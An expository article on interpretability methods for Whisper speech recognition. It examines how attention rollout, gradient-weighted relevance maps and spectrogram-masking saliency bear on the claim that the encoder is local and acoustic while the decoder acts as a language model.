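# What attribution methods reveal about the roles of encoder and decoder in Whisper-style speech recognition

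## Whisper's two halves and the claim about what each does

Whisper is an OpenAI model that transcribes recorded speech. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes the first versions, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, paired with transcripts. The model consists of two neural networks, an encoder that turns the sound into a sequence of vectors and a decoder that writes the transcript from those vectors one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Radford and colleagues chose an encoder-decoder Transformer, already a standard design, so that a new architecture could not explain their results.

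Whisper's encoder is commonly said to capture acoustic structure that is local in time, while its decoder acts as a language model (a model of which words tend to follow which) conditioned on the audio. Part of the support for this claim comes from attribution methods, which assign to each part of an input, or of a sequence inside the model, a share of responsibility for an output. In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Ellena Reid, writing as EllenaR (2023), applied one such method to the encoder of the smallest Whisper model and concluded that its attention is "highly localized". From separate experiments, such as giving the decoder padding in place of speech, she concluded that the decoder alone acts as a weak language model. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) call a similar division of roles "widely assumed" and dispute it. Much of the disagreement depends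 on what the claim means, which is hard to make precise without following some speech through the model.

### From sound to 1,500 vectors

A speaker might say "we had chicken with white lice" in a four-second recording. The pair "white lice" and "white rice" comes from Glazer and colleagues, who built test sentences in which the speaker says an unlikely word that sounds like a likely one. The rest of the sentence and its timings are hypothetical.

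Whisper works on 30-second windows, so the software pads the recording with 26 seconds of silence. At 16,000 samples a second, the window holds 480,000 numbers, from which the software computes a log-Mel spectrogram. Every 10 milliseconds, it takes a 25-millisecond slice and measures, on a logarithmic scale, the energy in each of 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces pitch. The result is a grid of 3,000 frames, as described in *DiCoW* (Polok, Klement and colleagues, 2025), which adapts Whisper to recordings with several speakers.

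Next, two small convolutional layers each compute new vectors from three neighbouring inputs at a time. The second layer moves two steps at a time, which halves 3,000 frames to 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. Apart from the overall scaling of the spectrogram, each vector at this stage depends on about 65 milliseconds of sound (five frames, 10 milliseconds apart, each 25 milliseconds wide). The model then adds to each vector a fixed pattern of sines and cosines that marks its place in the sequence.

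If the word "lice" runs from 2.0 to 2.4 seconds, it occupies vectors 100 to 119, counting from zero. The four-second recording fills the first 200 vectors, and the remaining 1,300 represent padding. The encoder keeps this indexing through to its output, whose 1,500 vectors are called the *encoder positions*.

### Attention, heads and the residual connection

So far no vector contains anything from more than a few hundredths of a second away. Attention, the operation at the core of the Transformer (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, *Attention Is All You Need*, 2017), lets each vector take in information from further away.

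In the encoder's self-attention, each position multiplies its vector by three learned matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update position *i*, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position *j* and divides by the square root of the key's length, d. It then passes the 1,500 scores through a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The output for position *i* is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

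$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The queries and keys determine which positions information comes from, while the values carry the information itself. How much position *j* contributes therefore depends on its value vector as well as its weight. A small weight on a long value vector can change the sum more than a large weight on a short one.

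A layer runs this operation several times in parallel with different matrices. Each copy is a *head*, and different heads can attend to different places. The layer joins its heads' outputs, mixes them with another matrix, and then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. In the encoder, attention runs in both directions, so the vectors for "lice" can include information from sound after the word as well as before it.

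In both steps, the model adds the result to the existing vector instead of replacing it, an arrangement called a *residual connection*. Position 110 therefore carries its own earlier content through every layer, even if every attention head puts all its weight on other positions, so a table of attention weights does not show everything that reaches the final layer.

The table would also be very large, since one encoder head has 1,500 × 1,500, or 2.25 million, weights for a single window. The smallest model has 24 encoder heads, for a total of 54 million weights, and the largest has 640, for a total of 1.44 billion. Examining them requires combining them somehow.

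| Model | Parameters | Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Vector width | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 39 million | 4 | 4 | 384 | 6 |
| base | 74 million | 6 | 6 | 512 | 8 |
| small | 244 million | 12 | 12 | 768 | 12 |
| medium | 769 million | 24 | 24 | 1,024 | 16 |
| large-v3 | 1,550 million | 32 | 32 | 1,280 | 20 |
| large-v3-turbo | 809 million | 32 | 4 | 1,280 | 20 |

EllenaR studied Whisper tiny, while Glazer and colleagues studied large-v3, which has 40 times as many parameters and eight times as many layers. Results for one model may not hold for the other. According to OpenAI's model card for *Whisper large-v3*, the model has the same architecture as the earlier large models except for a finer spectrogram, with 128 bands, and an extra token for Cantonese.

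The last row of the table, *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, bears on the division of labour between encoder and decoder. OpenAI made it by cutting the decoder of large-v3 from 32 layers to 4 and training the result further, with "a minor quality degradation" according to the model card. Four decoder layers on top of a 32-layer encoder can therefore do nearly everything the full decoder does for a transcript. The 28 removed layers may still have mattered in the original, since the remaining layers could have learned their functions during the further training.

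### Writing the transcript

The encoder runs once per window. The decoder runs once for every token it outputs, and each time it starts from the *prefix*, which consists of a few special tokens followed by the text so far. One special token marks the start of the transcript, one gives the language, one gives the task (transcription or translation), and an optional one switches off timestamps. The transcript of the preceding window can go before these tokens. Radford and colleagues sometimes included this earlier text in training, hoping the model would learn to use "longer-range text context to resolve ambiguous audio".

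A decoder layer has the two parts of an encoder layer, with *cross-attention* between them. Its self-attention works on the prefix and uses a mask that sets the weight of every token after the current one to zero. In cross-attention, the query comes from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the 1,500 encoder positions. Sound reaches the text only through this step. When the model predicts the word after "white", one would expect some heads to put most of their weight near positions 100 to 119. After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing the final vector with that token's stored vector, then turns the scores into probabilities.

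If X is the audio and y₁ to yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens of the prefix, the decoder's output is

$$P(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, X)$$

Jogi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings*, write the same expression with the encoder output in place of X and the prompt tokens as a separate condition. The expression is the textbook definition of a language model with conditioning on X added, and Radford and colleagues accordingly call their decoder "an audio-conditional language model".

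Any speech recognition decoder that writes token by token can be described as a language model conditioned on audio, so this description alone adds nothing to what we know from Whisper's architecture. It would also fit a decoder that used the prefix only to keep its place in the recording, or one that produced stock phrases regardless of the sound. The claim becomes informative when it specifies how much the probabilities depend on the prefix, under what conditions, and whether the encoder also performs some of the language modeling.

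Bayes' rule shows why people expect a clean split. Write c for the prefix "we had chicken with white". The odds of "rice" against "lice" are then

$$\frac{P(\text{rice} \mid c, X)}{P(\text{lice} \mid c, X)} = \frac{P(\text{rice} \mid c)}{P(\text{lice} \mid c)} \times \frac{P(X \mid c, \text{rice})}{P(X \mid c, \text{lice})}$$

The first factor on the right is about language and the second is about sound. Older speech recognisers had a separate component for each, a language model and an acoustic model. Whisper's training doesn't require its decoder to act as the language model and its encoder as the acoustic model. OpenAI trained both networks together on one objective, the probability of the correct next token, and any arrangement that gets the product right scores equally well.

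The architecture keeps the prefix out of the encoder, so any context that affects an encoder position must come from the sound. That context can include what the speaker says next. If the sentence had continued with "crawling in the bowl", that audio could have shaped the vectors for "lice", but the prefix would not yet have contained those words.

### What "local and acoustic" could mean

The weakest reading of the encoder claim is that, in each layer, most of a position's attention weight is on its neighbours. A plot of attention weights supports this reading more directly than any other.

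A stronger reading is that the vector at a position depends only on nearby sound. This does not follow from the first reading. Suppose every head attends only to positions within half a second, or 25 positions, on either side. After one layer, position 110, in the middle of "lice", has drawn on positions 85 to 135. Those positions have drawn on their own neighbours, so the range grows to 60 to 160 after the second layer and 35 to 185 after the third, which includes "chicken" if it occupies positions 40 to 60. Four such layers span two seconds in each direction, and the 32 layers of large-v3 would span 16. Vaswani and colleagues made the general point when they considered attention limited to a neighbourhood: the limit lengthens the path between distant positions but does not remove it. Whether any information about "chicken" actually reaches position 110 has to be tested, because local weights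 are compatible with either answer.

On the strongest reading, the encoder's only function is to process acoustics. This doesn't follow from the weaker claim either. Even if the vectors for "lice" depended only on positions 85 to 135, that stretch would contain the whole word and most of "white" before it, so the encoder could lean towards "rice" because "white rice" is a common phrase. The computation would then be both local and linguistic. There is some reason to take this possibility seriously. *BrainWhisperer* (2026), a system that uses Whisper to decode speech from brain recordings, builds on earlier interpretability work which found that the encoder shifts from representing phonemes, the individual speech sounds, to representing words in higher layers. Words are short enough for these representations to be local, but they are no longer purely acoustic.

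Processing can also be purely acoustic without being local. An encoder might, for example, estimate the background noise or the pitch of the speaker's voice over the whole recording and use the estimate to interpret a single blurred consonant. Evidence of long-range dependence therefore does not by itself show that the encoder has learned anything about language.

### What "a language model" could mean

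The claim about the decoder likewise has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest is that the decoder can still assign probabilities that follow the patterns of text when it has no usable audio. For example, given silence and a prefix ending in "white", it would assign "rice" a much higher probability than "lice".

A decoder could pass that test without using the ability in ordinary transcription. The stronger claim is that, when the recording is present, the prefix helps settle words that the audio leaves ambiguous. Testing this requires holding the audio fixed and changing the prefix, for instance from "we had chicken with white" to "the nurse combed out white", to see whether the odds of "rice" against "lice" change. If they don't, the encoder output determines the choice and the decoder's knowledge of word sequences has no effect on it.

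Jogi and colleagues in effect ran this test at scale on Whisper's large model. They put a list of 70 words in the prefix, including the rare words the speaker was about to say. Over eleven English datasets, the average error rate on those words fell from 23.7% to 18.0%. Errors on all other words rose from 9.1% to 11.6%, which the researchers attributed to the prefix holding a list where the model normally gets a preceding transcript. The audio was the same in both conditions, so the prefix can change which word the decoder writes. These results don't show how often it does so when it holds ordinary running text.

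Even if changing the prefix greatly increased the odds of "rice", that would not show that the decoder *alone* supplies linguistic context. The encoder positions for "lice" may already have favoured "rice" because they carried information from the sound of "chicken", in which case both networks supply context. The transcript cannot distinguish these cases. Glazer and colleagues played Whisper 700 sentences of the "white lice" kind, and in 153 it made a contextual error, writing the expected word instead of the spoken one. That count does not show which network was responsible, and they traced such errors to the encoder only by intervening inside the model. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (2026) reports correlational evidence that points in a similar direction. For English phrases with "up", the effect of a phrase's predictability in both Whisper's encoder and its decoder resembled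 the effect in models trained on text.

The strongest reading of the decoder claim, that all linguistic context comes from the decoder, is equivalent to the functional reading of the encoder claim, that the encoder does only acoustics. Experiments on the decoder alone cannot establish either, however fluent the text it produces, because their results would be the same if the encoder had also learned some of the same regularities.

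## How attribution maps are computed

Two kinds of attribution method can show what the transcript can't, such as whether the sound of "chicken" affects the word Whisper writes after "white". One kind combines the attention weights from a single run into a *relevance map*. The other damages parts of the audio or the encoder output and measures how much the prediction changes, producing a *saliency map*. Relevance maps take little compute but rest on assumptions about how information moves through the layers. Saliency maps need fewer of those assumptions but require thousands of runs.

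### Raw attention and rollout

The simplest map is one layer's attention matrix, averaged over its heads. It is less reliable after the first layer, because each position then represents more than its own sound.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured how closely attention weights match each word's importance to a prediction. They trained a six-layer Transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. The deciding word in this task is obvious. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, it is "key". To estimate each word's importance, they replaced it with an unknown-word token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. Attention weights correlated with importance at 0.69 in the first layer, about −0.1 in the third and fourth layers, and 0.29 in the last layer.

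Their remedy, *attention rollout*, traces the weights back to the input. Suppose position 110 puts a weight of 0.2 on position 100 in layer 2, and position 100 puts 0.3 on position 90 in layer 1. The route from 110 to 90 through 100 then counts for 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Rollout adds up these products over every possible route, which is what multiplying the matrices does. A position also keeps its own content through the residual connection, so Abnar and Zuidema first average each layer's attention matrix W with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

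$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2} W_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1$$

Each row of R sums to one, so row 110 gives the share that each input position contributed to position 110. In the last layer of the verb model, rollout raised the correlation with importance from 0.29 to 0.71. The gain was much smaller for sentiment classification with DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model. There the researchers measured importance by the gradient of the output with respect to each input word, and the correlation was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. They also warned that in a decoder, where tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, rollout favours the start of the sequence unless corrected.

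The weight of one half for the residual connection is a convention, and real models needn't follow it. *GlobEnc* (2022), which builds an attribution from more of the encoder layer, cites earlier measurements that point to a "huge impact" of residual connections. Getting this weight wrong can distort the whole map. A map can show total mixing even when the model keeps its positions well apart. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) describes the rollout of DINOv2-L, a 24-layer image model, in which all the rows are almost identical. Taken literally, this would mean that every part of the image ends up with nearly the same vector, but the model's vectors are distinct enough to label individual pixels well.

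Rollout is still used for speech. *Listening with Attention* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Whisper large-v3 with a version that gives more weight to heads with concentrated attention.

### Adding gradients

Plain rollout counts all heads equally and gives the same map whichever output one wants to explain. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) address both problems with gradients in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. One picks an output score y, such as the score of the token "rice", and computes the gradient ∇A = ∂y/∂A, which gives the rate at which y changes with each attention weight.

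The map starts as R = I, since before any attention each position contains only itself. At each layer, the method reduces the heads to one matrix:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\right]$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, the plus sign replaces negative results with zero, and E_h is the average over heads. A weight therefore counts only if it is present and increasing it would raise y. The update is

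$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

The first R on the right-hand side keeps what each position already had, as the residual connection does. The product ĀR adds what the attended positions accumulated in earlier layers. EllenaR used this update in her analysis of Whisper tiny, though the formula in her post, which she presents as approximate, omits the step that removes negative values.

An encoder-decoder model needs three matrices: R^ee for the encoder's self-attention, R^dd for the decoder's self-attention, and R^de for the relevance of encoder positions to decoder tokens. R^de starts at zero because the decoder has not yet taken in any audio. Before using the two self-attention matrices in the cross-attention rule, Chefer and colleagues normalise them. They subtract I, divide each row of the remainder by its sum, and add I back:

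$$\bar{R}_{mn} = I_{mn} + \frac{(R - I)_{mn}}{\sum_k (R - I)_{mk}}$$

Multiplying by gradients tends to make R − I small, and they wanted a position's own content and its context to count equally. At each cross-attention layer, with Ā now computed from the cross-attention weights, the rule is

$$R^{de} \leftarrow R^{de} + (\bar{R}^{dd})^{\top}\, \bar{A}\, \bar{R}^{ee}$$

The decoder's self-attention also passes audio relevance between tokens, through the update R^de ← R^de + ĀR^de. After the final update, each row of R^de is the token-to-audio map for one decoder token, with a relevance score for each of the 1,500 positions.

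The normalisation assumes that the encoder moves at most half of the relevance away from where the cross-attention put it. If a is one row of the gradient-weighted cross-attention, and S is the normalised part of R^ee, whose rows each sum to one, then multiplying a by I + S gives a + aS. The first term leaves the relevance in place, and the two terms have equal totals. If the encoder had copied information about "chicken" into the positions for "lice", and the decoder relied on nothing else, the map would still assign at least half of the relevance to "lice".

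### A diagonal without local attention

The identity matrix also affects how the encoder map looks. Take n positions and four layers in which attention is perfectly uniform, so that every position puts a weight of 1/n on every position. Let every gradient equal g = 0.1. Then Ā = (g/n)J, where J is the matrix of all ones. Because J times J is nJ, the four updates simplify to

$$R = \left(I + \frac{g}{n}J\right)^4 = I + \frac{(1+g)^4 - 1}{n}\,J$$

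For n = 3, the factor in front of J is 0.4641 / 3, or about 0.155:

$$R \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.155 & 0.155 & 0.155 \\ 0.155 & 1.155 & 0.155 \\ 0.155 & 0.155 & 1.155 \end{pmatrix}$$

Uniform attention weights all positions equally, but the map still has a strong diagonal. The diagonal stands out more in longer sequences, because the uniform part spreads over more entries while the diagonal entries of the identity stay at one. The table gives the ratio of a diagonal entry to any other entry for 1,500 positions, again with uniform attention and g = 0.1.

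| Map | 4 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 101 | 1.00 |
| Gradient-weighted map, before normalisation | 3,233 | 76 |
| Gradient-weighted map, after normalisation | 1,501 | 1,501 |

Rollout halves the identity matrix's share of the map at every layer, so the diagonal is prominent in a shallow model such as Whisper tiny but disappears at the depth of large-v3. In the gradient-weighted map, the diagonal remains at both depths. The same attention pattern can therefore produce a sharp diagonal or a flat map, depending on the attribution method.

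Each position does carry its own content forward, so the diagonal isn't exactly an error, but it provides no evidence about where attention goes. The identity matrix I adds to only one entry in each row, which corresponds to 20 milliseconds of sound. Any wider band must come from attention weights, so a wide band around the diagonal is still evidence that the weights that matter for the output are mostly local. The width is best judged after subtracting I, because a plot a few hundred pixels wide can make a line one entry thick look like a band.

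The band can also be narrower than the encoder's actual reach. In the example, the entries of a row of R − I sum to 0.4641. Of this, 0.4 comes from routes that use attention in one layer, 0.06 from routes that use it in two, and 0.0041 from routes that use it in three or four. If attention reaches only 25 positions to either side, information needs at least three layers to get from the middle of "chicken" to "lice". Routes that use three or more layers account for less than 1% of the off-identity relevance in total and would be invisible on a plot.

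This share depends on the units of y. Multiplying y by ten does not change the model's behavior, but it raises g from 0.1 to 1, and routes of three or four layers then account for a third of the total. A narrow band in such a map is therefore better evidence about direct attention than about how far information travels over several layers.

### What the rules leave out, and how they were tested

An attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, but rollout multiplies only the attention weights. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) notes that rollout does not represent the value and output projections, the normalisation layers or the feed-forward networks. Chefer and colleagues' propagation rules also omit them. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026), a critique of their method, describes it as rollout with positive gradients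 as extra weights.

The gradients restore a little of the missing information. Since the output at position *i* is the sum of the terms a_ij v_j, the gradient of y with respect to a_ij is the dot product of v_j with the gradient of y with respect to that output. The value vector therefore enters the map as a single number, which reflects how a small change in the weight would affect y. The rules do not record what the vector contains or whether a later feed-forward network discards it.

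Leaving out the value vectors can make a position look more important than it is. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) examined BERT, a text encoder that puts large attention weights on the token separating two passages. They multiplied each weight by the length of the transformed value vector and found that the separator contributed little, because its vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (rank correlation −0.69). Short vectors also offset large weights in the cross-attention of a German-to-English translation model. When the researchers used this cross-attention to match each translated word to its source word, including vector lengths reduced the alignment error rate in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%. Whisper's encoder could similarly put large weights on positions that contribute almost nothing, such as padding.

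Chefer and colleagues tested their method on images and on tasks that combine images with text, but not on audio. For question answering about images, they removed image regions or words in order of relevance and tracked the model's accuracy. If a map is right, accuracy should fall sharply when the most relevant parts are removed first and only slightly when the least relevant are. Their method generally did best on this test, though on models with only self-attention its results were close to those of their earlier method, from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which passes relevance backwards through all the components of the network and is harder to implement.

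The tested model closest to Whisper in design was DETR, an encoder-decoder model that detects objects in images and draws boxes around them. The researchers turned each row of R^de into a mask for one detected object and compared the masks with the true outlines in 5,000 images. Their method reached an average precision of 13.1 out of 100, compared with 7.2 for the earlier method, 5.6 for raw attention, and 0.1 for rollout.

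These scores show a clear ranking but not high accuracy. The researchers lowered the overlap required for a match from 0.5 to 0.2 because the baselines were barely better than chance under stricter thresholds. They also left out small objects. The competing methods had no rules for cross-attention, so the researchers adapted them using only the last cross-attention map.

One of their ablations matters more than the ranking for claims about Whisper's encoder. When they removed the self-attention matrices from the cross-attention rule, the score on DETR fell only from 13.1 to 11.5, so most of the performance came from adding up cross-attention, and the encoder map contributed a modest improvement. In the other tests, they read only the row for the token that the model used to classify. They never checked a complete encoder matrix row by row, but concluding that every position draws on nearby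 sound requires reading it that way.

### Masking parts of the spectrogram

Perturbation doesn't require a choice of how to combine layers, because it runs the whole model on each altered input. SPES (Spectrogram Perturbation for Explainable Speech-to-text Generation; Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) is a perturbation method for speech models that write one token at a time. For every token in the transcript, it produces one saliency map over the spectrogram and another over the prefix.

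The procedure first divides the spectrogram into patches. A clustering algorithm from image processing groups neighbouring cells with similar energy, so a patch tends to follow the outline of a feature of the sound, such as a resonance of the vocal tract. The algorithm runs at three scales, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second of audio. For the four-second "white lice" recording, that would mean 1,600, 2,000 and 2,400 patches. To limit computation, the number of patches stops growing once a recording exceeds 7.5 seconds.

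Next, SPES masks each patch with a probability of 0.5 and runs the model on the masked spectrogram, leaving the prefix unchanged. It repeats this 20,000 times. Masking sets the cells to zero, which in these normalised spectrograms is the average energy of the recording. Training had included similar blanks, so the masked inputs were not entirely unlike the training inputs.

For each run, SPES compares the model's probabilities for the next token with those from the intact recording. Its measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which sums over every token v in the vocabulary:

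$$r = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{P'(v)}$$

Here P is the original distribution and P′ is the distribution after masking. The KL divergence can detect changes that a simpler measure, the drop in the probability of the token the model wrote, would miss. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.6 for "rice", 0.3 for "lice" and 0.1 for "mice", and masking a patch swaps the last two probabilities. The patch evidently helped the model tell "lice" from "mice". The KL divergence is 0.22, while the probability of "rice" is unchanged.

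The last step assigns scores to individual cells of the spectrogram. If M_k is 0 for the cells masked in run *k* and 1 for the others, the score at time t and frequency f is

$$s(t,f) = \frac{\sum_k r_k\,(1 - M_k(t,f))}{\sum_k (1 - M_k(t,f))}$$

A cell's score is the average divergence over the roughly 10,000 runs that masked it. Those runs also masked about half of the other patches, so even a useless cell scores above zero, and only the differences between cells are informative.

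The prefix map is computed the same way, with the audio left intact. SPES replaces the vectors of randomly chosen prefix tokens with zeros, an idea taken from a technique called Value Zeroing, and repeats this 2,000 times. Fucci and colleagues then standardise each map separately, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and rescale the two maps jointly to compare how much a token depended on the audio and how much on the preceding text. But if masking audio caused ten times as much divergence in every run, the standardised audio map would not change. The final scores can therefore show which sounds and words stand out, but they are a poor guide to the overall balance between sound and text.

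To test *faithfulness*, the degree to which a map matches what the model relies on, Fucci and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring cells in steps of 5% and tracked the word error rate. The area under the curve, out of 100, was 92.5 for SPES. It was 71.4 when they masked individual cells instead of patches, and 65.0 for an older method that covers the spectrogram with noise except in random bubbles. Among the design decisions, the choice of KL divergence mattered most, and replacing it with the change in the written token's probability lowered the score to 87.4. The deletion test removes cells by the same zeroing that SPES uses to score them, which probably gives SPES some advantage over the noise method. The researchers used their own 113-million-parameter models rather than Whisper, partly to save computation and partly because Whisper translates only into English.

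### Masking the encoder output

A saliency map over the spectrogram covers the encoder and decoder together. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) isolates the decoder by masking the encoder output instead. The encoder processes the intact recording once. The paper's variant of SPES then runs the decoder, again 20,000 times, with whole encoder output vectors set to zero at random, and computes the scores as before. This gives each token one score per encoder position, with no frequency dimension.

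They masked each vector with a probability of 0.7, which gave the best deletion score on their development data, 61.5. A probability of 0.1 gave only 44.3, probably because neighbouring vectors carry overlapping information, so the model can still recognise a word when a few of its vectors are masked. Masking also sets a vector to zero but leaves it in the sequence, and the decoder still attends to it because softmax gives every position a positive weight.

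For the smallest of Papi and colleagues' models, transcribing the test recordings and extracting the cross-attention took about two and a half minutes on one GPU, while computing the saliency maps took about 27 hours. Papi and colleagues call SPES a "silver" reference rather than a gold one because no one has a true map to check its results against.

Comparing the two saliency maps can reveal *context mixing*, the blending of information from other positions into the vector at one position. Suppose Whisper outputs "rice", and the spectrogram map shows high scores for both "chicken" and "lice". The decoder might have read the positions for "chicken" directly, or the encoder might already have carried information from "chicken" into the positions for "lice". The second explanation is more likely if the encoder-output map has high scores only at "lice". If "chicken" has low scores in both maps,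 the result is harder to interpret, because the word stays in the prefix and masking its sound may therefore change little even if the encoder normally uses it.

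## What relevance maps show in Whisper and similar models

The claim that Whisper's encoder works locally comes largely from one relevance map, which EllenaR computed in 2023 from the 24 encoder heads of Whisper tiny. To her knowledge, nobody had previously tried to interpret the internals of a model that handles both audio and text. Each row of her map represents one of the 1,500 encoder positions and shows how relevant every position is to it.

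The speech in EllenaR's recording ends at about position 500, or ten seconds. Until then, the relevance stays in a narrow band along the diagonal. After that, every row points back to the end of the speech. She contrasted the band with attention in text models, which often depends on a token's meaning rather than its distance.

The band supports the weakest reading of the encoder claim, that most attention weight falls on neighbouring positions, but only to the extent that it is wider than the method's built-in diagonal. It is much weaker evidence for the stronger reading, that a position's vector depends *only* on nearby sound.

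### What the formula leaves open

The gradients in Chefer and colleagues' rule depend on which output score one differentiates, and Whisper produces many scores at every step of the transcript. EllenaR does not specify which score she used in either the LessWrong post or the earlier version on her own site.

What the map can show depends on which output she differentiated. If she had used the score of a single word such as "lice", the gradients would be large mainly in the rows the decoder read for that word and the rows that fed into them. Elsewhere, only the built-in diagonal would remain. A band across all ten seconds of speech fits better with an output covering the whole transcript, such as the sum of its token scores, unless she rescaled each row before plotting it. A map of the sum shows what mattered overall and could miss a distant word that mattered for one token.

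The missing step, which sets negative values to zero, could matter too. Suppose attention from position 110 to position 50 raises the output through one head and lowers it through another, with gradient-weighted values of 0.04 and −0.04. Chefer and colleagues' rule averages 0.04 and 0, giving a relevance of 0.02. Without the step, the average is zero, and a link that two heads use disappears from the map. Two negative values in successive layers would also multiply to give positive relevance. Her formula is only approximate, so her code may well include the step. If it doesn't, cancellation could have removed distant links as well as local ones, which makes the width of the band less informative.

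### The silence after the speech

In EllenaR's map, relevance is "highly localized" only in the 500 rows that contain speech. The other two thirds of the rows belong to the silence after the speech, and their relevance is not local at all. For example, the relevance for position 1,400 goes to the last word, 18 seconds away.

In the tutorial notebook *Quantifying Context-Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi (2025) points out that Whisper's encoder has no mask to exclude padding, so the silence added as padding takes part in attention like any other sound. In the "white lice" recording, this silence would be more than six times as long as the real audio.

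The padding rows show that the encoder's heads can attend across many seconds, so the narrow band during speech is learned rather than imposed by the architecture. If the map is right about these rows, they also contradict the idea that every vector depends only on nearby sound. It is unclear why the padding would depend on the end of the speech, but this may help the decoder recognise when to stop.

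The decoder can be sensitive to padding. In *NPUsper*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a live transcription system for phones and laptops that runs Whisper base on a few seconds of audio at a time. The system masks padded positions before the decoder's cross-attention. When they removed this mask for one test sentence, the token that had ranked first at the eleventh decoding step dropped out of the top three. Their inputs are much shorter than the 30 seconds that Whisper normally gets, so padding may matter less in ordinary use.

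### What an average over heads hides

In the comments under EllenaR's post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked how far each head attends and predicted that most, but not all, would be local. EllenaR replied that this looked true. She could restrict about four of the six heads in each layer to ten positions on either side without harm, but restricting the other one or two caused the damage she saw in her masking tests. She also attributed all mixing of information between positions to those one or two heads.

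She gave no statistics for individual heads, but her comments change what we should conclude from the map. The weakest reading of the encoder claim holds for most heads but not all. The stronger reading, that vectors depend only on nearby sound, is more doubtful, because the heads that use more distant sound are the ones that make the transcript worse when restricted.

A map that averages over heads can easily hide attention to distant positions. Suppose four heads spread their weight evenly over 21 positions, from ten before the current one to ten after it, while two heads spread theirs evenly over all 500 positions of speech. In the average, each position inside the band gets a weight of about 0.032 and each position outside it gets 0.00067. The band is 49 times as bright as its surroundings, so a plot would show a clean diagonal on a background that looks empty, even though the 479 positions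 in that background together hold 32% of the attention.

Chefer and colleagues adopted gradient weighting partly to avoid this distortion, but it does not fully solve the problem here. A gradient measures the effect of slightly changing one weight. That effect can be tiny for each of 479 positions even if removing all of them at once would change the transcript. Distant attention would therefore stand out only if a head concentrated it on a few positions.

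The diagonal band depends on position encoding as well as on the sound. *Speaking Clearly* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapted Whisper's encoder for compressing speech and tried removing its sinusoidal position encoding. The paper's measure of diagonal dominance then fell from 0.031 to 0.005 in head-averaged attention from a middle layer, for a recording of a speaker counting "one, two, three, four, four, three, two, one". Attention spread across the recording, with visible links around the repeated words.

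This result comes from one layer and one recording, and the model had never been trained to work without position information. Still, it suggests that the trained heads can match similar sounds far apart and that the position signal normally keeps much of their attention weight nearby. The weights in the intact model are concentrated near the diagonal, but this result casts doubt on the inference that the encoder has no use for content elsewhere in the recording.

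A separate, informal inspection of Whisper tiny suggests that long-range attention occurs in the last encoder layer. The plots show the raw attention of the first head in each of the four layers for one example. The diagonal was thin in the first layer and broader in the second and third. In the fourth, attention went mainly to the early part of the sequence, with vertical stripes where many positions attended to the same few places. The author concluded that attention in the first three layers is extremely local. The chatbot Claude wrote the descriptions of the plots, and the author checked them.

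One head per layer is too few to show that the last layer is special. If one or two of every six heads are non-local, as EllenaR reported, a sample of one head from each of four layers should contain about one non-local head on average, and it could be in any layer. The same author plotted the entropy of all 24 heads, which measures how widely each spreads its attention. Entropy rose slightly with depth, but one of the notable peaks was around head 15 (counting from zero), in the third layer. The inspection is still consistent with EllenaR's comment that some heads reach far.

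### From words to moments in the recording

Maps from tokens to audio describe a different step, in which the decoder uses the encoder output. Lee and colleagues averaged the cross-attention over all heads in each decoder layer of Whisper base and plotted it for selected tokens of one sentence. For content words, the attention peaked where the speaker said the word, and the peaks moved later in the recording as the transcript progressed. The peaks were sharpest in the last layer. For a punctuation mark, the attention was diffuse, with no clear location in time.

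One system uses the forward movement of attention through the recording to detect hallucinations, meaning text with no basis in the audio. For each new content word, it subtracts the previous content word's attention from the new word's and finds the largest increase and the largest decrease. When Whisper writes "lice" after "white", attention should increase near position 110 and decrease before position 100. If the largest increase comes earlier in the recording than the largest decrease, the system treats the new word as a hallucination and stops decoding.

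Whisper base hallucinated in 34.4% of cases without padding on 250 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. Stopping at backward shifts reduced this to 4.4%, and smoothing the signal brought it to 1.2%. When Lee and colleagues ignored punctuation, the remaining hallucinations disappeared and the rate of unwanted detections fell from 67.4% to 19.2%, then to 9.9% when they also ignored word fragments. So the contrast between content words and punctuation extends beyond the one sentence they plotted.

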